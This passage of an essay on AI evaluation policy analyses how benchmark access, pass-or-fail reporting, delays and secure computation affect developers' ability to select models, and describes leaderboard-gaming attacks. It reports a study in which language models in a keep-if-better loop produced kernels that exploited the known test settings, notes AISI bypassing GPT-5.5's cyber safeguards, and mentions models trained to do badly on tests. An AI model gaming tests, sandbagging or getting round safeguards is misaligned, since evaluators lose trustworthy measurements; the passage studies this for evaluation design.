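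The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. With 200 tasks, the standard error at 50% is about 3.5 points, so luck cannot explain most of the increase. Even with a perfect test, picking the best of 80 variants of the original agent in one round would gain as much only if the variants' true scores had a standard deviation of more than 12 points.

In a second experiment, the gain was smaller on the full benchmark than on the tasks used to select agents. The researchers selected agents using only 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. On those 50 tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, a gain of 24 points. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points, or about two-thirds as much. The gain on tasks not used for selection was slightly smaller still, because the full benchmark includes the original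 50.

The agents also improved on tests not used to select them, because selection had produced programming tools and working habits that were useful elsewhere. The agent selected on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the original agent and 30.7% for the agent selected on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the original agent's 20.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%.

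The agents also read their logs to decide what to change next, so choosing by score was not the only cause of their improvement. The researchers compared the full system with a version that always modified its latest working agent, whatever its score, and the full system did better on both benchmarks. But that version also lacked an archive of earlier agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the scores. Isolating it would require keeping the archive and randomly picking which agent to modify.

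Always keeping the top scorer may not be the best strategy over many rounds either. In the SWE-bench experiment, the best agent's ancestors from iterations 4 and 56 scored worse than their parents. A developer who kept only the winner of each round would have discarded them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this by guiding its search with a measure of how productive an agent and its descendants (a clade) are as a group.

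### The dispute over access to FrontierMath

A developer can select runs by score only if it gets results for its candidates while it is still choosing between them. This was the central issue in the 2025 dispute over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath. OpenAI had publicised a score of 25.2% for its o3 model, against a previous best of 2.0%. A LessWrong post then reported that the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped create the problems did not know OpenAI was involved, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

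Some critics accepted that OpenAI had probably not trained on the problems. The LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* argued that the problems were too valuable to waste on memorisation, but that a verbal agreement not to train on them did not rule out other uses. For instance, OpenAI could use them to check a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of another model's reasoning. The post did not claim that OpenAI had done this.

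A commenter argued that a good test helps even if nobody trains on it, because machine-learning research is "all about trying a bunch of stuff and seeing what works". Like the commenter in the earlier thread, they worried about OpenAI running the benchmark at will but saw no problem with Epoch AI testing only new releases. The formula supports this distinction because its multiplier is zero for one candidate and 1.54 for ten.

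Another commenter doubted that access to FrontierMath made much difference, because OpenAI could have set aside some of its own training problems or hired mathematicians to write new ones. The post's author conceded that hiring mathematicians would not have taken much longer, but doubted that reused training problems would work as well. The commenter's objection is about what OpenAI could have learned without FrontierMath, so it doesn't dispute that a developer can choose between runs using a test it never trains on.

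In its official response, Epoch AI said that client ownership was typical of commissioned work and that it should have told contributors about the arrangement more systematically. It promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start in future. It was also preparing the held-out set of 50 problems so that it could test models independently. OpenAI would receive the questions in that set but not the solutions. Epoch AI mentioned no limit in the response on using the other problems to compare candidate models. It later disclosed on its benchmark page that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had exclusive access to part of it, so rival developers could not use that part for selection.

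Nat McAleese, answering for OpenAI, denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3. His denial covers selection as well as training. The timing makes it plausible, since Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 the following month. But the denial applies only to those two models, and outsiders could not check it.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much such access could help. At 25% accuracy, a test of 300 problems has a standard error of 2.5 points, the same as in the running example. If OpenAI had ten versions of a model at about that accuracy, with a spread of 1 point in true accuracy, choosing by FrontierMath score would gain about 0.6 points.

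Right-or-wrong grading would have been much less useful for small models. A model at the previous best of 2.0% would solve only about 6 of the 300 problems, and weaker ones might solve none, so there would be almost no basis for ranking them. A developer with access to the solutions might get around this by measuring how much probability a small model gives to a correct solution, even if the model never produces it. *DataDecide* (Magnusson et al.) used this method on two programming benchmarks that were too hard for its small models, and agreement with the later ranking of larger models rose from near chance to 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, the method did not help predict which larger models would solve more problems.

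## Does a pass-or-fail result remove the selection value?

An evaluator worried about helping developers could stop releasing scores and report only whether each run falls above or below a fixed threshold. Under this threshold-only reporting, each result conveys at most one bit. A developer who receives the results can still use them to choose among its runs, and one bit per run can improve that choice a great deal.

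### Ten runs and one bar

In the earlier example of ten independent runs with normally distributed capabilities and an error-free test, a developer with full scores gains an average of 1.54 standard deviations over a random pick. If it sees only pass-or-fail results, it can do no better than pick at random among the runs that passed, or among all ten if none passed.

If each run has a 10% chance of passing, the bar lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and passing runs average 1.755 above the mean. At least one of ten runs passes 65.1% of the time. Otherwise the developer has to pick a failing run, and these average 0.195 below the mean. The expected gain is 0.651 × 1.755 − 0.349 × 0.195, or about 1.075 standard deviations.

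For *k* runs and a bar *z* standard deviations above the mean, which a share *p* of runs passes, the same calculation simplifies to

gain = (φ(*z*)/*p*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹).

Raising the pass threshold increases the first factor, the average lead of a passing run, but reduces the second, the chance that at least one of *k* − 1 runs passes.

| What the developer learns about each run | Bits from ten runs | Gain from ten runs | Gain from 100 runs |
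|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | at least 21.8 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| Whether it passes a bar that half of runs pass | 10.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Whether it passes a bar that one in five passes | 7.2 | 1.21 | 1.40 |
| Whether it passes a bar that one in ten passes | 4.7 | 1.075 | 1.75 |
| Whether it passes a bar that one in 100 passes | 0.8 | 0.23 | 1.68 |

A pass mark at the median gives more than twice as many bits of information as one that a tenth of runs pass, but the developer gains less from it. Most of that information distinguishes bad runs from mediocre ones, which doesn't help the developer find the best run. With ten runs, the most useful single pass mark lets about a fifth of runs pass and gives the developer nearly four-fifths of the gain from full scores.

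The number of runs matters just as much. A developer with a hundred runs gains seven times as much from the highest bar in the table as a developer with ten. A developer who may submit only two runs gains 0.56 from full scores, which is less than a developer with ten runs gains from a pass-or-fail result with the bar at the median. With one run, the selection value is zero however detailed the result. An evaluator who wants to limit selection should therefore pay more attention to the position of the bar and the number of submissions than to the number of bits in the result.

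Measurement error reduces all these gains by the same proportion. In the running example, the developer gains 0.57 points from the full scores of ten runs. With only pass-or-fail results, it gains 0.40 points if the pass mark is set so that 10% of scores pass, and 0.30 points if it is set at the median.

An evaluator would probably set the bar by considering all developers' models. If the bar were 10 points above the average score of one developer's runs, only about one run in 10,000 would pass. All ten runs would almost certainly fail, and the developer would learn nothing about which to keep. The results would start to help it choose between runs once its models scored within a few points of the bar.

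### Recovering a score from verdicts

These figures are based on one verdict per run. A developer who can submit the same run repeatedly can recover something close to a score from the verdicts.

Suppose the pass mark is 200 correct answers out of 400, and a run gets 212. The developer adds a small program that leaves some questions blank, chosen without regard to difficulty. The developer then searches for the number of blanks at which the run starts to fail, halving the range of possibilities with each submission. Nine submissions are enough, because nine pass-or-fail results can distinguish 512 cases and there are only 401 possible numbers of blanks. This run would fail after roughly 25 blanks. About half its answers are correct, so the developer can infer that its original score was about 12 above the pass mark. The error in this estimate is about 0.6 percentage points, much less than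 the test's own standard error.

Chance error can reveal the score even without such tricks. If the evaluator draws 400 new questions for each submission, a run exactly at the bar passes half the time and a run 1 point above it passes about 66% of the time. The pass rate therefore shows how far the run is from the bar. A developer can estimate the accuracy of a run near the bar to within about 0.31 points from 100 verdicts, compared with 0.25 points from 100 full scores, so 100 verdicts give about as much information as 64 scores. This doesn't work far from the bar, where the run always passes or always fails.

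### Climbing on one bit a round

An evaluator could also use a moving bar, reporting only whether each new run beats the developer's previous best. If the developer submits ten runs in turn and the test makes no errors, the developer finds the best of the ten and gains the full 1.54 standard deviations. Later runs seldom set a new record, so the answers convey only about 6.2 bits in total, compared with 10 bits from the median bar, but the gain is nearly twice as large.

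The developer can then build on each success by making a variant of its current best model, asking which of the two is better, keeping the winner and repeating. Suppose the variants' true accuracy has a spread of 1 point around their parent's, and the evaluator tests each model on 400 new questions every round. The developer gains an average of 0.11 points per round. After 100 models, it has gained nearly 11 points, compared with 5.7 from the ten rounds of ten models described earlier, in which it saw full scores. It gains more because it has 99 rounds instead of ten. However, this method requires nearly twice as many tests, and the developer must wait for each result before training the next model.

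However, one-bit climbing can make a model worse. If variants average half a point worse than their parent, a developer that accepted every apparent win would lose about 0.12 points of true accuracy per round, because worse models would often win by luck. To avoid this, the developer would have to repeat each comparison or require a clear lead.

*Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) studies how much a search loses by receiving comparisons instead of scores. The searcher adjusts *n* numerical settings to minimise a loss, without knowing which way to move each one. An optician fitting glasses searches this way, changing the lens and asking whether the new one is better or worse. The analysis assumes the loss has the shape of a smooth bowl, with one lowest point and limits on how flat or sharply curved it can be.

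A searcher may see a noisy value of the loss at any settings it chooses, or it may learn only which of two choices probably has the lower loss, with less reliable answers as the two losses get closer. With noisy values, no method can guarantee an expected error that shrinks faster than √(*n*/*T*), where *T* is the number of queries and the error is the final loss minus the minimum. Jamieson and colleagues' comparison-only method achieves *n*√(*n*/*T*), ignoring logarithmic factors. At either rate, halving the error takes about four times as many queries.

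The method picks one setting at random and finds a range that must contain its best value. It then uses comparisons to narrow the range, as a player guesses a number from answers of "higher" or "lower". When an answer is unreliable, the method repeats the comparison until the result is reliable. It then moves on to another setting.

The extra factor of *n* could be large for a problem with many settings, and the paper leaves open whether a better method could remove it. Training a language model is also unlike minimising a smooth, bowl-shaped function, and each query might require a new training run. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how many runs a developer would need. It does show that reducing scores to comparisons need not stop a search or change how its error shrinks with more queries.

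This theory assumes that the searcher can compare any two choices, but a developer given only a fixed pass mark cannot rank two runs that both pass unless it uses something like the blank-answer trick. The theory also assumes that each comparison has new random errors, which repetition averages out. If the hidden questions are fixed, however, repetition doesn't remove the luck of which questions were included.

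### Language models in a keep-if-better loop

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) tried this kind of search on GPU kernels (small programs that run on a graphics chip) written by the language models Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Ten of the tasks came from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

Each search began with a working program. In every round, a model proposed a new version, and the test system ran it in three known settings, such as three sizes of input. The score measured how close the program came to the chip's maximum speed, and was zero if any output was wrong. The loop kept the new version only if it scored higher than the current best. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program once in a setting not used in the search.

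Of 65 completed searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original in the known settings. In 37 of the 53, the program was also correct and at least 5% faster in the unseen setting. Some gains were much larger. For one cryptographic task, GPT-5.5 produced a program 46 times as fast as the original in the known settings and 27 times as fast in the unseen one.

The other 16 wins did not carry over to the unseen setting. In nine cases, the model had tuned the program only for the known settings. Compared with the original, one program by Opus 4.7 ran 8.1 times as fast in the known settings but 10% slower in the unseen one. In another case, Opus rewrote a routine, which doubled the speed in the known settings. The unseen setting used that routine much more heavily and exhausted the chip's fast memory, so the program ran at a third of its original speed. Nobody could have found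 this problem by looking for code that treated the known settings specially.

Two more programs gave wrong answers in the unseen setting, which ran parts of their code that the known settings never used. Three relied on patterns in the known data or sizes, such as an even spread of work, that did not hold there. The last two were harmless, because the original program already ran at nearly the chip's limit in the unseen setting, so no improvement could have shown up.

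Gallego had not told the models to exploit the test. Keeping whatever scored higher was enough to preserve versions that did so.

Four of the 37 successes are doubtful because the descriptions of three tasks mistakenly disclosed the unseen setting and the models wrote special code for it. Gallego ran new searches on those tasks with and without the disclosure, and the special code that depended on it disappeared without it. In one task, GPT-5.5's program was 2.3 times as fast as the original in the unseen setting with the disclosure, but only 0.68 times as fast without it. Excluding these four successes leaves 33 of 53 wins, or 62%, that carried over without such help.

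The study did not isolate the effect of selecting on one bit a round, because the models also saw the program's speed and correctness in each known setting, any error messages, and a history of earlier attempts. Gallego estimates that this feedback came to 2,000 to 3,000 bits per search, while the decisions to keep or reject a version conveyed only 10 to 15. The models could also reason about the code and propose sensible changes without any feedback. The study did not include a loop that kept versions at random, which would have shown how much of the gain came from selection.

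Gallego also ran each search only once, apart from repeats of three Opus searches. One repeat succeeded again, another failed in the unseen setting by a different route, and the third never beat the original program, so the exact share of wins that carry over is uncertain. Most of the wins were real improvements, but a large minority would have misled anyone who looked only at the score.

### How far can a reused test mislead?

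The failures are a consequence of adaptive reuse, which means testing repeatedly on the same hidden questions while choosing each new candidate in light of earlier results. A theorem in Gallego, based on standard arguments from statistics, limits how far this can inflate a score. Suppose that a test contains *N* randomly drawn questions, that scores range from 0 to 1, and that the developer receives at most *k* bits of feedback in total. Then, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than

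√(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2*N*).

The proof counts the candidates that the developer could have submitted. Each bit of feedback at most doubles the number of paths the search could take, so *k* bits allow at most about 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates. Each candidate depends only on the feedback that led to it, so all of them could have been listed before anyone drew the questions. Ordinary statistics then limits the chance that a given candidate gets a very lucky score, and adding up these chances limits the chance that at least one does.

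For large *k*, the possible overstatement grows as √(*k*/*N*), where *k* is the number of leaked bits and *N* is the test size. On the 400-question test, with 95% confidence, the limit is about 7 points with no feedback, 12 points after 10 bits and 30 points after 100 bits. In the kernel experiment, each search used three test settings. Limiting the overstatement to a tenth of the score's range after ten rounds would take about 530 settings with one-bit feedback, and about 67,000 with the detailed feedback that the models received.

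These limits are worst cases, and an honest developer would usually do much better. But one-bit comparisons can produce overstatement that grows at the same rate as these limits if candidates can recognise individual test cases and behave differently on each. Gallego simulated an attack on 48 test cases with six comparisons, and the final candidate's score rose by an average of 14 points out of 100 with no change in its true quality.

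The theorem limits only false gains. A developer can use one bit to pick the better of two very different runs, and the resulting improvement could be any size. Reporting fewer bits makes the scores more trustworthy but may leave developers with most of the real gain.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Adaptive reuse was a problem in machine-learning contests long before it was one in language-model evaluation. Kaggle, a platform that hosts such contests, typically ranks entrants publicly using some hidden answers and decides the winner using others. To prevent overfitting, it limits how often people can submit and, to some extent, how many digits of their scores it shows.

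Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described a simple attack on such rankings. An entrant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Each set that beats chance contains a little information about the hidden answers, which the vote combines. They proved that the attack works even if the organiser rounds scores to steps of 1/√*n* for *n* questions, which is 5 percentage points on a 400-question test. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran a version of the attack on 1,000 questions. The displayed accuracy rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, although the entrant had no model and would still have been guessing on new questions.

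The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. If the margin is 1 point, the displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. This keeps the full record of answers short, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) explains that the Ladder's guarantee depends on that. With ordinary scores on *n* test examples, the error in the displayed best result can grow as √(*k*/*n*) after *k* submissions. With a suitable margin, the Ladder limits the error to about the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, so even a thousandfold increase in submissions has little effect.

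Blum and Hardt also checked whether the Ladder would hide real progress. They took 1,785 submissions by 200 teams from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality and recalculated the rankings with a version that sets the margin automatically. The order barely changed, and the few changes in the top ten involved score differences that were not statistically significant. They suggested that requiring a clear improvement might encourage entrants to submit better work.

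A developer whose runs are similar would lose more. In the self-adjusting version, a new run must beat the previous best score by one standard error of the difference, which is about 2.5 points when both runs answer the same 400 questions. If luck did not affect the previous best score, a run that is truly 1 point better would clear this margin about 27% of the time, and an equally good run about 16% of the time. The developer would miss many small improvements, but could keep working until they added up to a gain large enough to detect.

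Zheng found that an entrant can still exploit the self-adjusting version by swapping pairs of answers, and recommended a fixed step instead. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a step of 10 points needs about 1,000 questions, and a step of 1 point needs about a million. With 400 questions, the step would be about 14 points. A Ladder with a step that large would hide the differences between similar runs and many of the differences between models that outsiders want to compare.

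*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a different approach, the reusable holdout. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, uses one set of data that the analyst can see and another that stays hidden. For a capability test, these could be practice questions and hidden questions of the same kind. When the developer asks about a model, the algorithm compares the model's results on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the practice result, which the developer could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

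Thresholdout uses its budget only when a practice score is misleading, so a developer who isn't overfitting can ask many questions. The developer also learns which apparent improvements are false and can discard them. This makes the reusable holdout a better tool for choosing runs than an ordinary hidden test, which gradually becomes less reliable with reuse.

Both methods protect the hidden questions while still reporting real improvement, so an evaluator who wants scores to stay meaningful has good reason to use them. But neither is designed to withhold help from the developer, and over a long search they could help the developer more by steering it away from lucky results.

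### Limits on submissions

A test can leak a lot of information over several years even if no single release looks harmful. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, give the example of ARC Prize, which runs contests on a benchmark of abstract puzzles. By 2024, ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same private set of 100 tasks, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

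Luck alone could produce some impressive results on that scale. If 10,000 systems with a true accuracy of 50% each took a 100-question test, with independent errors, the best score would be about 69%. Real entries answer the same tasks and often resemble each other, so luck separates their scores less than this. But entrants can also learn from earlier scores. Each score out of 100 conveys up to 6.7 bits, and by the theorem above, an entrant who had seen about 43 such scores could in principle have overstated its result by any amount. Entrants can build on other people's successes if those people publish their scores and methods, although the 10,000 scores were not all part of one search.

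Limiting each developer to a few submissions slows the leak and directly reduces the selection value. Such limits are still needed when results are coarse. Zheng showed that even a ranking without scores can reveal the hidden answers to someone with two accounts. The entrant uses one account to submit a set of answers and the other to submit the same set with one answer changed. Whichever account ranks higher has the correct answer to that question. The entrant repeats this for each question until it has all the answers. The Ladder is also vulnerable to multiple accounts, because its error grows much faster with the number of accounts than with the number of submissions. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission gets at least as much information as from an ordinary leaderboard.

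This happens in real contests too. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest to identify structures in dental scans, who counted only each team's latest submission. The organisers later found several accounts with identical scores on many parts of the test, which was implausible for independently trained models. When the account holders did not reply to questions, the organisers removed the duplicates.

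An evaluator who deals with a few known AI companies can check identities more easily than the organiser of an open contest, but must still decide what counts as one submission. If a company can enter ten checkpoints as separate products, a limit of one submission per product still lets it choose among ten runs.

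## Does delaying a result make it useless for selection?

An evaluator who already limits submissions can also delay the results. Suppose a developer finishes ten training runs in January and must release one in March, but the scores don't arrive until May. The scores can't help it choose which run to release in March, though they could help it choose a better one to swap in later as an update. They can also help it decide which recipe to use for its next model and which general methods to trust, such as a way of filtering training data or picking checkpoints.

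A late score loses its value for these later decisions only if its lesson has gone out of date. Let *ρ* be the correlation between how much each option helped when the evaluator tested it and how much it helps when the developer finally uses the result. If the spread stays the same, the gain from choosing the top scorer becomes

*e*ₖ × τ × *r* × *ρ*.

If, for illustration, *ρ* halved every six months, a result would keep 63% of its value after four months and 25% after a year. A lesson about the best settings for one model may stop applying when the developer changes the model's size, while a reliable way of comparing data collections could stay useful for years.

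### Six rounds a year or two

Suppose a developer takes two months to train each batch of ten runs and builds it on the winner of the previous batch. If the developer gets the scores at once, it completes six rounds of selection a year. If the scores arrive four months late and it waits for them, each round takes six months, so it completes two. With 400 questions and the favourable assumptions used earlier for repeated selection, each round gains 0.57 points, so the yearly gain falls from 3.4 points to 1.1.

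The developer could use the waiting time to train more runs. Training thirty runs per round instead of ten would raise the gain per round to 0.76 points, or 1.5 points a year, which recovers little of the loss.

Overlapping experiments work much better if the batches don't depend on each other. One batch might compare ten ways of filtering data, and the next might compare ten training schedules. The developer starts a new batch every two months and adds the best option from each batch to its recipe when the scores arrive. The first scores come after six months, and another set comes every two months after that.

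| How the developer works | Sets of scores used in the first year | Gain in the first year | Gain in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| Four-month delay, waits, ten runs per round | 2 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Four-month delay, waits, thirty runs per round | 2 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Four-month delay, overlapping experiments | 4 | 2.3 points | 3.4 points |

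If experiments overlap and the gains from different parts of the recipe add up, the developer loses two rounds in total to the delay, however many years development continues. Real development probably falls between the two cases. A team can test a data filter without knowing which training schedule won. But the Darwin Gödel Machine can't choose which agent in its archive to modify until it has the earlier scores, because it favours higher-scoring agents.

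### The theory of delayed feedback

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses a general version of this problem. A learner repeatedly chooses among options but finds out how well each choice did only some rounds later. For instance, a website must keep choosing advertisements before it has recorded whether earlier visitors clicked. The paper measures loss as regret, which is the total reward from always choosing the best single option minus the total reward the learner earned.

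In the simplest case, each option's results are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Joulani and colleagues showed how to adapt any method designed for immediate feedback. The adapted learner keeps a queue of results for each option. When the original method asks to try an option, the learner takes a result from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, it keeps choosing the option until a result arrives. Since all results for an option come from the same distribution, it doesn't matter which trial produced which result, and the original method learns as if there were no delay. The only extra cost comes from choices made while waiting:

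expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ × *G*ᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is than the best one, and *G*ᵢ is the expected maximum number of option *i*'s results that the learner is awaiting at any one time. If a recipe is 1 point worse than the best and the learner never awaits more than two of its results, the delay adds at most the loss from using that recipe for two more rounds. This limit is the same after ten rounds or a thousand, so delay adds to the total loss rather than multiplying it.

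The guarantee is weaker if the options' merits can change in any way over time (the adversarial case). With a constant delay of *d* rounds, the method runs *d* + 1 copies of the learner in rotation, so each copy gets its last result before its next turn. Each copy learns from only one in every *d* + 1 rounds. When regret without delay grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the limit on total regret becomes √(*d* + 1) times as large. In the example, four months is two rounds, so the developer would run three separate lines of work and the limit would rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

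Later work reduced this penalty for a learner that sees only the results of the options it chose. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, proved a limit of order √((*KT* + *D*) ln *K*), where *K* is the number of options, *T* is the number of rounds and *D* is the sum of all the delays. With ten recipes and a two-round delay on every result, *D* is 2*T*, and the limit is only about 10% higher than with no delay.

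Delayed results don't necessarily prevent learning even when they are pooled. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (2017) considers a learner that receives combined results without knowing which choices produced them. If the options' merits are fixed and the learner knows limits on the delay's average and variance, the delay adds only two terms to the regret bound of the paper's method for each inferior option, one for the average and one for the variance.

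These theorems assume a fixed list of options, so they don't cover methods invented during the delay. They also don't cover a developer that builds each batch on the previous winner, because its early choices determine which options exist later. This is the case where a four-month delay removed two-thirds of the yearly gain. The simplest result also assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome, which would be false if an evaluator held back surprising scores for longer.

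Even an additive loss can matter over a short period. Two lost rounds are a third of a six-round year but only a thirtieth of a ten-year programme at the same rate. The theorems give upper limits on regret, and Joulani and colleagues had matching lower limits only for a learner that sees how every option would have done. They believed the contrast between additive and multiplicative losses was correct but had not proved it in general.

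### How quickly do new models replace old ones?

A four-month delay is long by current standards. In July 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Newer figures show a similar pace. A later table from Epoch AI lists 13 successive leaders from September 2024 to June 2026, with a median of 52 days between their releases. The last, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June and still ranked above every July release in the table. In November, the three biggest US developers released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). One was Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks first with a score of 174 on Globaia, a site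 that charts Epoch AI's index. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in Epoch AI's table, but Epoch AI periodically recalculates the whole index, so the two scores may be on slightly different scales.

Some of these changes at the top may not be real. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, even when the uncertainty ranges overlap. Its July analysis showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still leading, 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5, while the later table puts Fable 5 ahead by 0.8. Counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

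Losing the top place also doesn't make a model's recipe obsolete. In seven of the twelve changes in Epoch AI's later table, one OpenAI model replaced another. A company's next model probably reuses much of what worked in the last one, so a test of the old model may still help with the new one. The release dates make a two-month cycle plausible. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, OpenAI's leading models came out 28 to 65 days apart. But companies can work on several models at once, and release dates don't show how long each took to train.

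### Warnings also expire

If scores arrive too late for a developer to use in a release decision, they also arrive too late for anyone else to use to influence it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem by launch, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI was testing safeguards rather than capability, but timing matters in the same way for both. If AISI had reported the flaw four months after launch, attackers could have used it throughout those months.

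Delay matters less for slower decisions. A legislator drafting a rule for next year's models can work from a trend, and Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a four-month delay amounts to only about 5 points. But a trend misses sudden changes. Epoch AI dates the current, faster rise from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In early January 2025, someone with four-month-old results would have seen a best score of 130. Extrapolating at 6 points a year, the rate for models without this kind of reasoning, would have given about 133. The best released model scored 142.7, a gap equal to about eight months of progress at the new rate.

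Policymakers have also run into this problem with published research. The first International AI Safety Report, which summarises the evidence for governments, came out in January 2025. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that an early update followed later that year because an annual report could not keep up. It cites a study in which the length of software tasks that the best systems completed half the time rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. If growth was steady, a reader in August with four-month-old results would have thought the figure was about an hour.

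Whether delay hurts safety users more than developers therefore depends on how each uses the results. A late result may be useless to a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release, while a developer running independent experiments loses two rounds only once. But a developer that builds every batch on the previous winner loses most of its yearly gain, and someone studying long-term trends loses little. Developers can also use their own tests while they wait, and many outsiders have none. Delaying results equally for everyone is thus a poor way to help safety users without helping developers.

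### Embargoes, deployment and final rankings

An evaluator can delay results for a fixed time, until the developer has deployed the model, or until a competition closes. Under a four-month embargo, for example, a developer could postpone its release until the scores arrive, though few would want to wait that long when a leader typically keeps its place for seven weeks. The developer could also easily plan overlapping experiments around the fixed date. An evaluator could reduce the harm to people who use the scores for safety by giving them to a regulator at once and to the developer four months later, provided nobody passes them on.

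To keep a score from influencing which model the developer deploys, the evaluator can withhold it until after deployment. If the evaluator tests only the deployed model, the score also can't help the developer choose among its other runs. It may still suggest whether the new training recipe improved on the last one, but a developer usually changes many things between models, and one score can't separate their effects.

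The evaluator must also define deployment carefully. If small releases count, a company could offer ten versions to small groups of customers, collect ten scores and then choose which version to offer everyone. But a company may never release a model widely. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the closest rival at carrying out cyberattacks was Anthropic's Mythos, which was still unreleased. Under a rule that withheld results until public release, nobody would have seen the results for one of the most capable models.

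In a competition with a final hidden ranking, such as those on Kaggle, entrants submit their final systems before the organiser reveals any scores on the last set of questions. They can't adjust their entries to those scores, so adaptive reuse doesn't inflate the final results. Delaying results doesn't give this protection if the evaluator keeps using the same questions, because developers can still adapt to them, only more slowly. Organisers therefore need new questions for each competition to keep the benefit.

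But once the competition ends, its results can help the field choose methods. Suppose 100 entries vary as much as the field's models in the running example, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 400 questions, the top scorer's true accuracy would be about 24 points above the average entry's, compared with the 0.57 points a developer gains by choosing among ten similar runs. If the winner publishes its method, an average entrant that can copy it could gain most of those 24 points in its next model. The final ranking might account for little of this gain if a public leaderboard had already shown who was ahead.

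## Can an intermediary or secure computation keep the result from the developer?

If an evaluator gives results to a regulator but not to the developer, the developer might still learn them, either because somebody passes them on or because it works them out itself. A developer that runs the test on its own servers can see every question and answer, so it can do the grading itself. To keep the result from the developer, the evaluator has to run the test somewhere else as well as restrict who receives the report.

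### A threshold-only protocol

Suppose a regulator needs to know only whether a model scores above the threshold that triggers extra safeguards. The developer won't share the model's weights (its parameters), nor will the evaluator share its questions. They could proceed as follows.

1. The developer commits to one model by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights and settings. Changing a single weight would change the hash, so the developer can't swap in another model later. A limit of one commitment per release also stops it from entering ten runs and keeping the best.
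2. The evaluator commits to the questions, the grading rule and the bar in the same way. It then can't pick harder questions or move the bar to fail a particular model. If the bar is secret, the evaluator must add a long random number before computing the hash. Otherwise the developer could hash all 401 possible bars on a 400-question test and see which one matches.
3. Both parties inspect and approve the code that will run. Unchecked code could copy the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator.
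4. The test runs where neither party can see the other's inputs. The developer can't train on the questions or grade its own answers, and the evaluator can't copy the model.
5. The program compares the score with the bar, sends one signed bit to the regulator and deletes everything else. The signature stops anyone from altering the verdict on the way, and the deletion leaves no score to leak.

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proposed a forerunner of this protocol. Its starting point was Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose engines ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. The goal was to let a buyer test a seller's AI system and learn only whether it passed or failed, without either party seeing the other's secrets.

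In their version, the seller learns the verdict and could gradually learn about the test by submitting many models. They therefore add random noise to the comparison, which lets the evaluator reuse *n* test cases on roughly *n*² models. With the constants in their theorem, however, reliably separating models 10 points above the bar from models 10 points below it would take several million test cases.

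The protocol also has two weaknesses that secrecy can't fix. The hash doesn't show that the developer later deploys the model it committed to, so somebody has to check again at deployment. The developer could also commit to a model that it has trained to do badly on tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes making evaluations robust to this as a very difficult open problem.

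### Three ways to run it

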